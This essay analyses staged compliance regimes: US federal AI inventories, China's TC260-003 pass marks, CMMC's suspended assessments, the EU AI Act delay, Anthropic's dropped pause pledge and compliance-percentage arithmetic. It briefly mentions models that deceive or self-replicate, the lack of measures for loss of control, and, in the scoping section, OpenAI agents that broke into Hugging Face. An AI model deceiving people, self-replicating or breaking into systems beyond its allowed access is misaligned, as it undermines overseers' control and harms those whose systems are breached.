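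Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, and more than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some required information about safeguards, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count by a small data project called AI Analytics, lists testing before deployment as established for 45 of the 445, in progress for 82 and not stated for 318. Agencies first published these inventories before the April deadline, and a blank entry doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

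The deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that it was still developing its monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The FBI had completed none of the requirements for the nine deployed uses it disclosed in January, and its parent department had still not published an update as of August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

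Other agencies relabelled their systems. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Customs and Border Protection did the same for a mobile identity tool without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had already filled in. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot" although it had been operating since September 2025. Some of these changes may have been correct, but outsiders cannot tell without written reasons.

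Everything else therefore depends on first deciding which systems are high-impact, and that decision has its own false-pass rate. Agencies classified 110 uses as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Many did so because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said that this can be very hard to determine, and that asking whether the AI is part of the decision process at all would be much easier. Her test would cover more systems, and assessors would probably agree on the answer more often.

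An outside examination of five high-impact systems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found gaps of a different kind. The inspector general for tax administration found that two systems had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments that followed older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the quality of the data and found it fit for use, but only one system had records of such testing. They may well have done the checks, but without records a second assessor can't repeat them or tell whether the first assessor got them right. The IRS said it had introduced standard procedures in July 2026.

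### China's numerical pass marks

China's first set of checks for chatbots and similar services has numerical pass marks. Its standards committee for information security issued TC260-003, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, in February 2024, and a national standard followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. When people inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, 96 percent must be acceptable.

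One of the paired refusal tests catches a model that answers too much and the other catches a model that refuses everything, so they correspond to two of the four tests of a valid check. A numerical pass mark also lets anyone calculate part of the false-pass rate. A model that gives acceptable answers 88 percent of the time would reach 90 percent on 1,000 random questions in about 3 percent of attempts. If its developer drew ten such samples and reported the best, its chance of reaching 90 percent would rise to about a quarter.

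The provider writes the question bank and may carry out the assessment itself, so it could train its model on the questions. The authorities' own tests help because questions that a developer hasn't seen are harder to prepare for. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were putting batches of questions to companies' models as part of a mandatory review. An employee of one company said that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons and that the process took months. A developer that isn't given reasons for a failure won't learn from it what to repair.

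Many of the 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and other people's legal rights. The document also tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and to misuse for malware or biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these.

| First set | What it covers | Size | Who judges | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
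| Cyber Essentials | Common attacks from the internet | Five controls | An outside certifier | A technical study, and fewer insurance claims |
| M-25-21 | Government AI that affects rights or safety | Seven practices | Mainly the agency using the AI | Agencies stopped or withdrew some uses, but the inventories don't measure harm prevented |
| TC260-003 | Training data, answers and refusals | Numerical pass marks, with 31 risks | The provider or an assessor it hires, then the regulator | Test results, with no published link to later incidents |

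### Are the first checks merely the easy ones?

All three sets leave out some of the most serious dangers in their field. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common attacks, not advanced ones. China has a pass mark for discriminatory answers but none for self-replication. Critics of small first sets can cite these gaps as examples of easy duties being introduced first, and a company certified only for those duties will look safer than it is.

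OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 for a federal law shows what happens when designers put the dangerous things in from the start. It proposes that companies evaluate severe risks, publish reports, hire auditors every year, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this list "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". She goes through what each duty needs before it can work:

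| Duty | What it needs first | How ready it was in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety reports | A fixed format, a place to file, and someone to rule on what companies may withhold | Templates exist in company reports, SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Whistleblower protection | A definition of "severe risk" | Older laws offer models to copy |
| Incident reports | A definition of a critical incident | A US law on cyber incidents still lacked a settled definition four years after it passed |
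| Annual audits | Common standards and qualified auditors | Neither exists in a usable form |
| Evaluation before release | Agreed methods, expert staff and secure computing | No accepted measure for loss of control or for AI that speeds up its own development |

The duties that could start soonest mostly require disclosure, while those aimed most directly at preventing catastrophe depend on measurements that do not exist. The critics are therefore right about the likely result. But if a legislature enacted the bottom row of the table now, it would not get the protection that row describes, because CAISI would have no accepted way to fail a model for being hard to control.

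Under the ranking rule, a check on the gravest danger, with r = 100, would prevent only as much harm as a perfect check with r = 1 if it passed 99 percent of unsafe systems. Check B has an r of only 6 but prevents 5.4. A broad check that no one could fail would have f = 1 and prevent nothing, however serious its subject. It could even do harm, since a developer could cite the pass as reassurance.

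The rule also assumes that a failed check leads to a repair. Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the agency was most overloaded. Publishing the findings might embarrass a company into waiting, and the blueprint keeps developers liable for severe harm, but liability wouldn't undo a catastrophe. Under M-25-21, a failure is supposed to end the use of the system, and this stronger consequence is presumably part of the reason some agencies preferred a new label.

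Dependability alone is not enough. For example, a test of whether a company has filed its contact details has a very low f but almost no r. The argument for starting with a small set of checks holds for something like the five controls, where investigators began with real attacks and worked back to what would have stopped them.

That defence doesn't justify leaving the hard measurements for later. The inventory in the weight-store example prevented nothing by itself but was still worth paying for early, and the same is true of methods for detecting loss of control. Khan makes a similar case for assessors, whom the blueprint would need long before its audits could begin. Because the United States has only about five frontier developers, she suggests that government assessors might be quicker to set up than a certified private industry, and easier to keep independent of the companies. They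 would need money for scarce experts, and a draft House bill implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan also warns Congress against cancelling state laws before the federal replacement works, because that would remove the simple duties that already apply before anyone can check compliance with the demanding ones.

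## Moving from the first phase to full obligations

The move from a first set of checks to full obligations often goes wrong. In 2026 the US defence department suspended outside assessments of its suppliers four months before they were due to begin. The European Union postponed part of its AI Act, and Anthropic gave up a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. All three had reasons, though some were better than others. US drug regulation has allowed products to be sold before the evidence is complete since 1992, so it offers a much longer record of what happens after the first phase.

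### The parts of a transition

The defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has all the usual parts of a transition. It covers companies that handle government information while working for the department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

A contractor must pass an assessment against a list of security requirements before it can win certain contracts. If it falls short, it can write a remediation plan listing each unmet requirement. TrustedSec's *CMMC Conditional Status* explains that the contractor then gets a conditional status, provided it scores at least 80 percent and already meets certain requirements that no plan may defer. The department's acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025) limits this status to 180 days. The status expires if the contractor has not completed its plan by then. If that happens during a contract, the department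 can use its normal contractual remedies and the company cannot win further awards that require the status, according to language quoted by Snodgrass (2025) in *CMMC Update*.

Since January 2025, senior acquisition officials have been able to waive the assessment requirement. A waiver lifts only the assessment, so the contractor must still protect the information, but nobody from outside checks whether it does (Pivot Point Security, 2026).

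The 180-day limit is an automatic gate, since the status lapses without an official decision. Other gates require a decision, as when Google DeepMind's governance body must find a safety case adequate before a release. The difference matters most when nobody acts, because a model that needs approval stays unreleased, while the first phase continues if ending it requires someone to impose a new duty or withdraw a permission.

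Automatic gates can still be weak if they accept weak evidence. Under the rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a contractor that assessed itself also closes its remediation plan by assessing itself again. It can therefore meet the deadline by reporting that it has fixed everything.

### CMMC's planned phases

Since 2017, contractors have had to follow a federal security standard if they hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret and includes many technical drawings. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a think-tank analysis, says the government largely relied on contractors' own reports of compliance for eight years. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies were not applying the standard consistently, and the department set up CMMC in 2020 to check their compliance. After companies complained about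 the cost and complexity of the first version, the department announced a simpler one in 2021 and completed the programme rule in 2024.

The revised scheme has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and contractors assess themselves every year. Level 2 applies the 110 requirements of the federal standard to companies with controlled unclassified information. Some of these companies may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information must be assessed by an accredited private firm every three years. The assessors read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected controls. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive work, and government assessors carry out the assessments.

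The department planned to bring these levels into its contracts over three years, so that contractors could prepare and the assessment industry could grow.

| Phase | Planned start | What it brings in | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment for many Level 2 contractors | Suspended |
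| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

This makes CMMC an unusually clear test of the idea that self-reports can come first and audits second. Contractors had already had the underlying duties for years, and only the strength of verification was due to change.

### Why the department suspended the second phase

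On 13 July 2026 Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed a memorandum that immediately suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones. The department had needed two formal rules to create the timetable. According to the National Law Review, officials may ask contractors only for self-assessments during the suspension. According to Mondaq, they must also remove the outside-assessment requirement from existing contracts. Contractors must still protect the information, and the department says it will enforce this duty through self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

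MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* gives Davies's reasons. She said that prohibitive costs, "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" and a complicated timetable were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defence work.

The costs are high for a small firm. The department estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessors and the rest to preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration, which represents small firms, put the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000. If both figures are right, the assessment accounts for only about a sixth of that total. Much of the remainder would pay for new systems, encryption and security staff, which contractors handling this information should have had since 2017. CSIS notes that some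 critics don't separate the cost of the assessment from the cost of these security measures. A company that must spend several hundred thousand dollars before it can pass was probably not meeting the standard, so its bill partly reflects how much the first phase missed.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. According to Executive Gov, about 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification. Each certificate lasts three years, so the 92 organisations would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year, or about 290 each, which is more than one every working day.

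GAO warned the department in March 2026 that it had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials answered that such factors were outside their control and that they could issue waivers. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme, and the department accepted its recommendation to plan for a shortage. Four months later, the shortage was one of the grounds for suspension.

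Some people in the industry dispute that assessors were the bottleneck. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026), a statement from a company that sells security services to contractors, claims that many assessment firms had spare capacity for months because contractors were not ready. Both accounts could be true, because companies put off an expensive assessment until they need it. Assessors can therefore be idle a year before a deadline and overwhelmed when it arrives.

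Small suppliers have the strongest complaint. Large contractors often demand Level 2 from subcontractors that do not currently need sensitive information, in case they need it later. A firm seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can bid, whereas established competitors have already done so. These are good reasons to require fewer assessments but weaker reasons to stop requiring any, since stolen weapons data does the same damage whatever the size of the company that lost it.

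### What the review produced

Davies gave a task force 60 days to review the programme and another 15 to report. Edwards (2026) reported in *Kirsten Davies* that the department expected to finish by late September, with possible results ranging from "an overhaul to small tweaks".

The department settled what would happen in November before the review ended. In an acquisition memo of 3 September, it reinforced the pause by instructing contracting officers to remove outside assessments and keep the Phase 1 self-assessments. Six days later, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause and some reform. Most respondents had a stake in the programme, so the figure is weak evidence about whether outside assessment would have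 improved security.

Her more substantial criticism was that "Compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment examines a company at one moment, although its defences and attackers keep changing, and CMMC did not address the machinery on suppliers' production lines. Both points count against relying on a three-year certificate. But a self-assessment also describes a single moment, with the added disadvantage that the company grades itself.

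The responses seem to have complicated the department's case. *CMMC Pause*, by the security firm Hive Systems, draws on Federal News Network's reporting to describe internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often blamed software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion over which information needed protection, and some also blamed assessors' fees. In October the task force set out several options, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. None had official approval or a date.

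The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for assessment preparation, necessary repairs and the assessor's fee. He still didn't want a lower standard. He said he and the task force had both concluded that marking sensitive information more clearly would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

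Outside assessment has continued in the meantime. MeriTalk describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, itself an assessment company, in which 78 percent of respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards CMMC certification. About 22 percent had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts. Fewer than a quarter of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Legal liability gives companies another reason to be careful. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) recounts how two suppliers agreed in November to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments. The case concerned conduct going back to 2018, so wrong self-reports can take years to come to light this way.

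### The EU moves its high-risk duties

Under the original AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants would have applied from August 2026. For AI inside products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date was August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun.

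The European Commission argued that companies lacked the means to comply. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards defining adequate testing or record-keeping, and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the duties. Industry groups added that companies would waste money on systems they might have to rebuild once the standards were published.

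Civil society groups and data protection authorities, among others, objected that people would go longer without protection from systems that already affect their jobs and benefits. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change them significantly. Some systems launched during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to comply.

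The Commission first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which prevent the Commission from prolonging the first phase by failing to declare the standards ready. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026.

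### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses the chance to study the most capable models and influence how others handle them. Anthropic also doubted that any company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It offered its safety roadmap and regular risk reports in place of the pledge.

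Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would set a company back. A company that misses the gate now mostly has to publish an explanation, whereas before it had to stop work. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing much, but the new policy lets a company in a close race continue, which is when it has the strongest motive to overlook a weakness.

Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would not reduce the total risk, but that has no bearing on whether its safeguards are adequate. More time might relieve a shortage of standards or assessors, but only an agreement or a law that binds competitors would keep them from continuing while one company pauses.

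### Thirty years of accelerated drug approval

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. Patients get promising drugs years earlier, and the FDA accepts that some will turn out not to work.

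The health department's inspector general reviewed the results in a 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*. Of 278 applications approved this way by the end of 2021, 104 had incomplete trials. Many of these approvals were recent and their trials were not yet due, but 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date, in the worst case by almost 12 years.

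*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Of these, 29 had received full approval, manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and seven still had no final decision. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of the 46, so at least nine uses received full approval without that evidence. Even when the second phase arrives on time, it can be weaker than patients were led to expect.

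The FDA was slow to withdraw Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, because withdrawal needed a new decision. The agency approved the drug in 2011, and a large trial published in 2019 found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it must set the conditions for the trial by the date of approval. Manufacturers must report progress every six months, and the agency has a faster withdrawal procedure. Requiring the trial to start before approval is probably the most useful change, because a company has more reason to recruit patients while it is still waiting for permission to sell, and patients have less reason to join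 a trial once they can get the drug without it. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, and the company said the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. It is too early to know how far the reform will reduce long delays, and accelerated approvals still don't expire on their own.

### Why second phases slip

In all these cases, the costs are more concentrated than the benefits. A small contractor can show Congress a quote for $200,000, but nobody can identify the weapons design that an assessment would have kept safe, and the benefit of keeping it safe is spread over the whole country. The imbalance was greater for Anthropic, which would have borne most of the cost of a pause while sharing the benefit with everyone. Second phases have some organised supporters, mainly assessors and firms that have already paid for certificates. The Cyber AB,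 which accredits CMMC assessors, has defended the programme. Because these groups earn money from the rule, officials can easily discount what they say.

The first phase also looks like full compliance. CMMC contractors post scores and affirm every year that they meet the requirements, so when the department suspended the outside assessments, it could accurately say that every security duty remained. Similarly, a drug under accelerated approval looks to the patient like any other approved drug. Suspending an audit produces no visible failure, because audits would have revealed most of the failures.

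Delay can then lead to more delay. Companies that prepared early have paid for work their competitors avoided, so they may wait next time. Assessors leave the field or stop hiring because the work they expected has not arrived. When the new date approaches, there are again too few assessors and too many unprepared companies, so the case for another postponement is as strong as before.

The cases differ in what happens by default and in how hard it is to change.

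| Case | If nobody acts | How the second phase moved |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Phase 2 | Outside assessments begin on the set date | Officials suspended them by memorandum |
| EU high-risk duties | The duties begin on the set date | Parliament and the member states amended the law |
| Anthropic's pause | The company must stop until safeguards are ready | The company rewrote its own policy |
| Accelerated approval | The drug stays on sale | Trials ran late and withdrawals took years |

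### When a delay is worth having

Delaying a check makes sense when it would work badly now and much better later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check would run for 36 months if it started now, and that a perfect check would prevent one unit of harm a month. If the check misses 60 percent of breaches today, starting now prevents 36 × 0.4 = 14.4 units. If waiting a year would cut the misses to 20 percent, the check would run for only 24 months but prevent 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 units, so waiting is better. If the improvement took 18 months, both options would prevent 14.4 units, and if it took longer, starting now would be better.

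There is usually a third option: begin with the weak check and replace it after a year. That prevents 12 × 0.4 + 24 × 0.8 = 24 units, more than either of the other options. Waiting is better only if the early check's burden outweighs its benefit, or if it would interfere with the better check, for instance because companies would build their systems around the wrong standard. Every month of waiting is a loss if nothing improves in that time.

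By this measure the EU had a fairly good case for postponing the duties that depend on missing standards, but a weaker one for duties that companies could have begun without them, such as keeping basic records. The defence department's case was weaker still, because the security standard already existed and there were some trained assessors, though too few. The department could have required outside assessment for its most sensitive contracts and added others as capacity grew. The narrower restart that its task force has discussed would do something like this.

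### Designs that resist slippage

A default date is the simplest protection. The full duties begin on a fixed day unless a named body postpones them, gives its reasons in public and sets a new date. The protection is stronger when postponement takes more effort. A memorandum was enough to stop CMMC Phase 2, whereas the EU needed about eight months of legislation to postpone its duties, and it set firm new dates. Illinois wrote the 2028 start of its AI audits into a statute, so the legislature would have to pass another law to move it. That makes justified delays harder as well as convenient ones.

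Permission that expires automatically puts pressure on the company instead of the regulator. European drug regulators grant a comparable conditional approval for one year at a time, and the manufacturer has to apply for renewal. An AI law could give a developer temporary permission to deploy a model above a certain capability, which would lapse unless an outside auditor confirmed the remaining safeguards by a set date, so the company would want the audit to happen. But the company has to believe that the regulator would let the permission lapse. If that would cut off thousands of hospitals and businesses from a widely used model at once, the regulator would probably extend the permission. A ban on new customers or on further training may therefore work better as the first consequence.

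None of this helps if there are no auditors, so the first phase should fund them. A scheme could pay for outside assessments of a random sample of companies from the start. Assessors would gain paid practice, and the regulator would learn how accurate the self-reports were before deciding how much auditing it needed. Small companies may also need help with costs. CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans for the one-off costs of CMMC, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programmes that can cover some of these costs.

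Waivers can relieve pressure that would otherwise cause the whole second phase to fail. CSIS thinks that starting Phase 2 on time might have required many of them. GAO is right that routine waivers would have made the programme meaningless, but each one would at least have identified an unchecked contractor and an official who had accepted the risk. If waivers also expire and the regulator publishes how many it has granted, outsiders can see how much of the second phase is in force.

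## How a compliance percentage is calculated

A gate can depend on a percentage, as conditional status for defence contractors does, so it matters how people arrive at one. The usual formula is a fraction:

Compliance percentage = 100 × (total weight of requirements counted as met) ÷ (total weight of requirements counted as applicable)

A requirement's weight is a number that reflects its importance. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to the number of requirements met divided by the number that apply. Someone must first decide which requirements apply, how much each one matters and which ones the developer has met.

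### One developer, four results

Suppose a developer faces 20 checks. Four are critical and have a weight of 5 each, and the other 16 are minor and have a weight of 1 each. The developer passes every minor check but fails two critical ones, because a single employee can open the store of model weights and nobody monitors how the company uses the model internally.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
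| All checks count equally | 18 / 20 | 90% |
| Critical checks count five times as much | 26 / 36 | 72% |
| As above, with the two failed checks declared not applicable | 26 / 26 | 100% |
| Every critical check must pass | 2 of 4 passed | Fail |

The developer is equally safe in every row. To reach 100 percent, it might argue that a cloud company stores the weights and that its own monitoring duty begins only at release, but the employee could still copy the weights. A reader who saw only the percentage couldn't judge either argument.

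An average lets success on minor checks make up for failure on critical ones, which is reasonable only if the minor checks reduce the same risk. *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, published in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets a different rule for each level of the defence department's CMMC programme. At Level 1, a contractor must meet every requirement to pass. Level 2 gives requirements different weights. Level 3 counts each requirement as one point, but a contractor needs a perfect Level 2 score before starting Level 3, so the equal weights can't hide a gap in the more basic protections.

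### The decisions behind the fraction

The Department of Defense has answered most of the questions that a scoring rule raises, most fully in its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020). The methodology scores contractors against the 110 requirements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in its federal standard for sensitive information.

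Before an assessment starts, the contractor must specify which systems it covers. Under the scoping rules in eCFR, systems meant to handle the sensitive information are subject to all the Level 2 requirements. Factory machinery and test equipment may also hold such information, but companies often can't secure them fully. At Level 2, the assessor therefore only reads what the contractor's security plan says about them, while at Level 3 assessors check them against all the requirements. A contractor could therefore get a perfect Level 2 score even if a machine that stores weapon drawings is poorly protected.

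A scope can be too wide. According to MeriTalk, small defence contractors complain that unclear markings can lead them to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. For an AI developer, the important question is often whether the scope includes internal use. A percentage that covered only released products would have left out the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

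The scorer must also decide what counts as one requirement. The NIST standard has separate requirements for password complexity, password reuse and temporary passwords, but only one for incident handling, which includes preparation, detection, analysis, containment, recovery and user response. Splitting requirements can by itself raise a score. A developer that meets nine out of ten requirements scores 90 percent. If it splits each of the nine into three parts and leaves the failed one whole, it meets 27 out of 28, or 96 percent.

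Weights can correct some of this. NIST doesn't rank its requirements, so the department assigned each one a value according to the damage its absence could do:

- 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of sensitive information. Failing to control removable media is an example.
- 3 points if the effect is specific and confined. Unencrypted information on a mobile device is at risk, but the same information on the network is not.
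- 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect, as when a company lets a new user have an old user's identifier too soon.

These values are a matter of judgement. Five small lapses lower the score as much as one gap that could expose the whole network, but a ratio of 50 to 1 might be more accurate. In principle the weights should reflect r, the harm that each requirement prevents, but estimates of r for AI are so uncertain that a developer could defend many different sets of weights.

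Partial credit is another source of disagreement, and the department mostly gives none. If a company has completed 75 percent of its rollout of multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, it still hasn't met the requirement, even if it has a plan to finish. However, it loses 3 points instead of 5 if it already covers remote users and administrators. This strictness makes sense for a control that attackers can avoid by finding an account without it.

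The Department of Defense is more lenient about exceptions. If a software update invalidates an encryption module's certification, the company can still count that requirement as met while it works on a fix. It can do the same for a laboratory machine that can never comply, as long as the company's security plan describes the exception. The department sets no standard time limit for temporary deficiencies, so a perfect score can include protections that are not fully in place.

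The formula also needs a rule for requirements marked "not applicable". CMMC counts them as met, whereas the formula above removes them from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a developer faces 20 equally weighted checks, declares eight not applicable and fails three of the remaining 12. It scores 9/12, or 75 percent, if it removes the eight, and 17/20, or 85 percent, if it counts them as met. Some exclusions are clearly justified. For example, a company that bans remote access has no remote sessions to encrypt. Even then, the department expects a policy and procedure to stop anyone from turning on remote access by accident, so the company has to support its claim that the requirement doesn't apply.

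The rules on evidence can matter more than the arithmetic. CMMC assessors cannot accept drafts or unofficial policies. The 2020 method has three levels of assessment, which use the same scoring but give different degrees of confidence, so a 104 that a contractor awarded itself is officially weaker evidence than a 104 from an inspection. A contractor's own assessment, based on its security plan, gives "Low" confidence. If trained department staff review the plan, confidence is medium. For high confidence, they must also verify that the protections exist, for instance by examining recent scans or watching a demonstration.

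The last decision is which date the percentage applies to. Contractors normally need a new assessment only every three years. A percentage for an AI developer could go out of date much faster, because the company may replace the model, give it new tools or change its safeguards within weeks.

### MORSECORP's two scores

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement. Of the standard's 110 requirements, 44 are worth up to 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. The last is the security plan, which has no point value because nobody can carry out the assessment without it. A contractor that had a plan but met no other requirement would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 = 313 points, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. A score S therefore represents a share of (S + 203) / 313 of the available points.

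The 80 percent needed for conditional status is calculated differently. Under the rule in eCFR, the contractor divides its score by 110, so it needs 88 points. A contractor with a score of 88 has lost only 22 of the 313 points, so it keeps 93 percent of them. A score of zero counts as 0 percent under the rule, although the contractor still has 65 percent of the points. The average score of 51 in a 2026 survey of contractors, described in MeriTalk's *Study* (2026), could be given as 46 percent if divided by 110, or as 81 percent if calculated as the share of the 313 points kept.

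Points also determine which repairs a contractor with conditional status can put off. The contractor can delay only requirements worth one point, plus federal validation of encryption that already works. Some one-point requirements can't be delayed either, including escorting visitors and keeping logs of physical access. This rule is a compromise between averaging all the checks and requiring every critical one to pass.

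MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The reported score is about 98 percent of the way up the 313-point range, and the consultant's is about 19 percent.

Ridgway, Simon and colleagues report in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* that the consultant found MORSECORP had implemented only about 22 percent of the controls. That unweighted figure is close to the weighted 19 percent, so the weighting explains almost none of the difference between the two scores. Time probably doesn't explain it either, since the company would have had to lose 246 points in 18 months. The difference must come mostly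 from conflicting judgments about which requirements MORSECORP had met.

MORSECORP also admitted that it had lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* dates the end of that period to 21 January 2021, the day the company submitted its score of 104. The official method doesn't allow a score without a plan. MORSECORP also admitted using an outside company for email without ensuring that it met the required security standards, which an assessment limited to MORSECORP's own computers might have missed.

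The company did not correct its score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government subpoenaed it. The new score was still higher than the consultant's (Arnold & Porter, *Civil Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again*, 2025). In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims, so a false score can carry legal liability.

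One settled case can show how wrong a self-reported score can be, but it isn't enough to estimate how common such errors are. The department's "Low" confidence label was justified here, and the same label applies to many of the scores the department relies on while outside assessments are suspended.

### When every item is correct

Even if an honest and competent assessor judged every requirement correctly, the percentage might be a poor measure of safety maturity. Adding up points treats each requirement's contribution as independent, but safeguards often depend on one another.

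The Department of Defense says that if a company doesn't limit access to authorised users, all its other access controls become ineffective. But under the defence method, a company with only that gap loses 5 points and scores 105, or 98 percent of the available points. If the method also deducted points for the 21 other access controls, the company would lose 54 points and score 56, or 83 percent, which might still be too high if unauthorised people can log in.

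A compliance percentage can also misrepresent risk when safeguards are layered. Suppose an attacker must get past three independent safeguards, and each stops 90 percent of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If the developer loses one safeguard, it still has 67 percent of them, but one attempt in 100 succeeds, ten times as many as before. If the safeguards aren't independent, and any attempt that gets past one gets past them all, one attempt in ten succeeds even when the developer has all three. The percentage is 100 in both the first and last cases because it doesn't account for whether the safeguards fail together.

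Multiplying scores can reflect some of this dependence. MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance* (2026) reports that Kiteworks, a company that sells compliance technology, gave defence contractors average scores of 78.2 for compliance maturity and 74.9 for how they managed the suspension of CMMC. Kiteworks multiplied the two measures to get an index of 60.0. A simple average would have been about 77, or 17 points higher. Whoever calculates such an index has to establish whether weakness in one area undermines strength in the other, which would justify multiplying, or whether one can compensate for the other, which would justify averaging.

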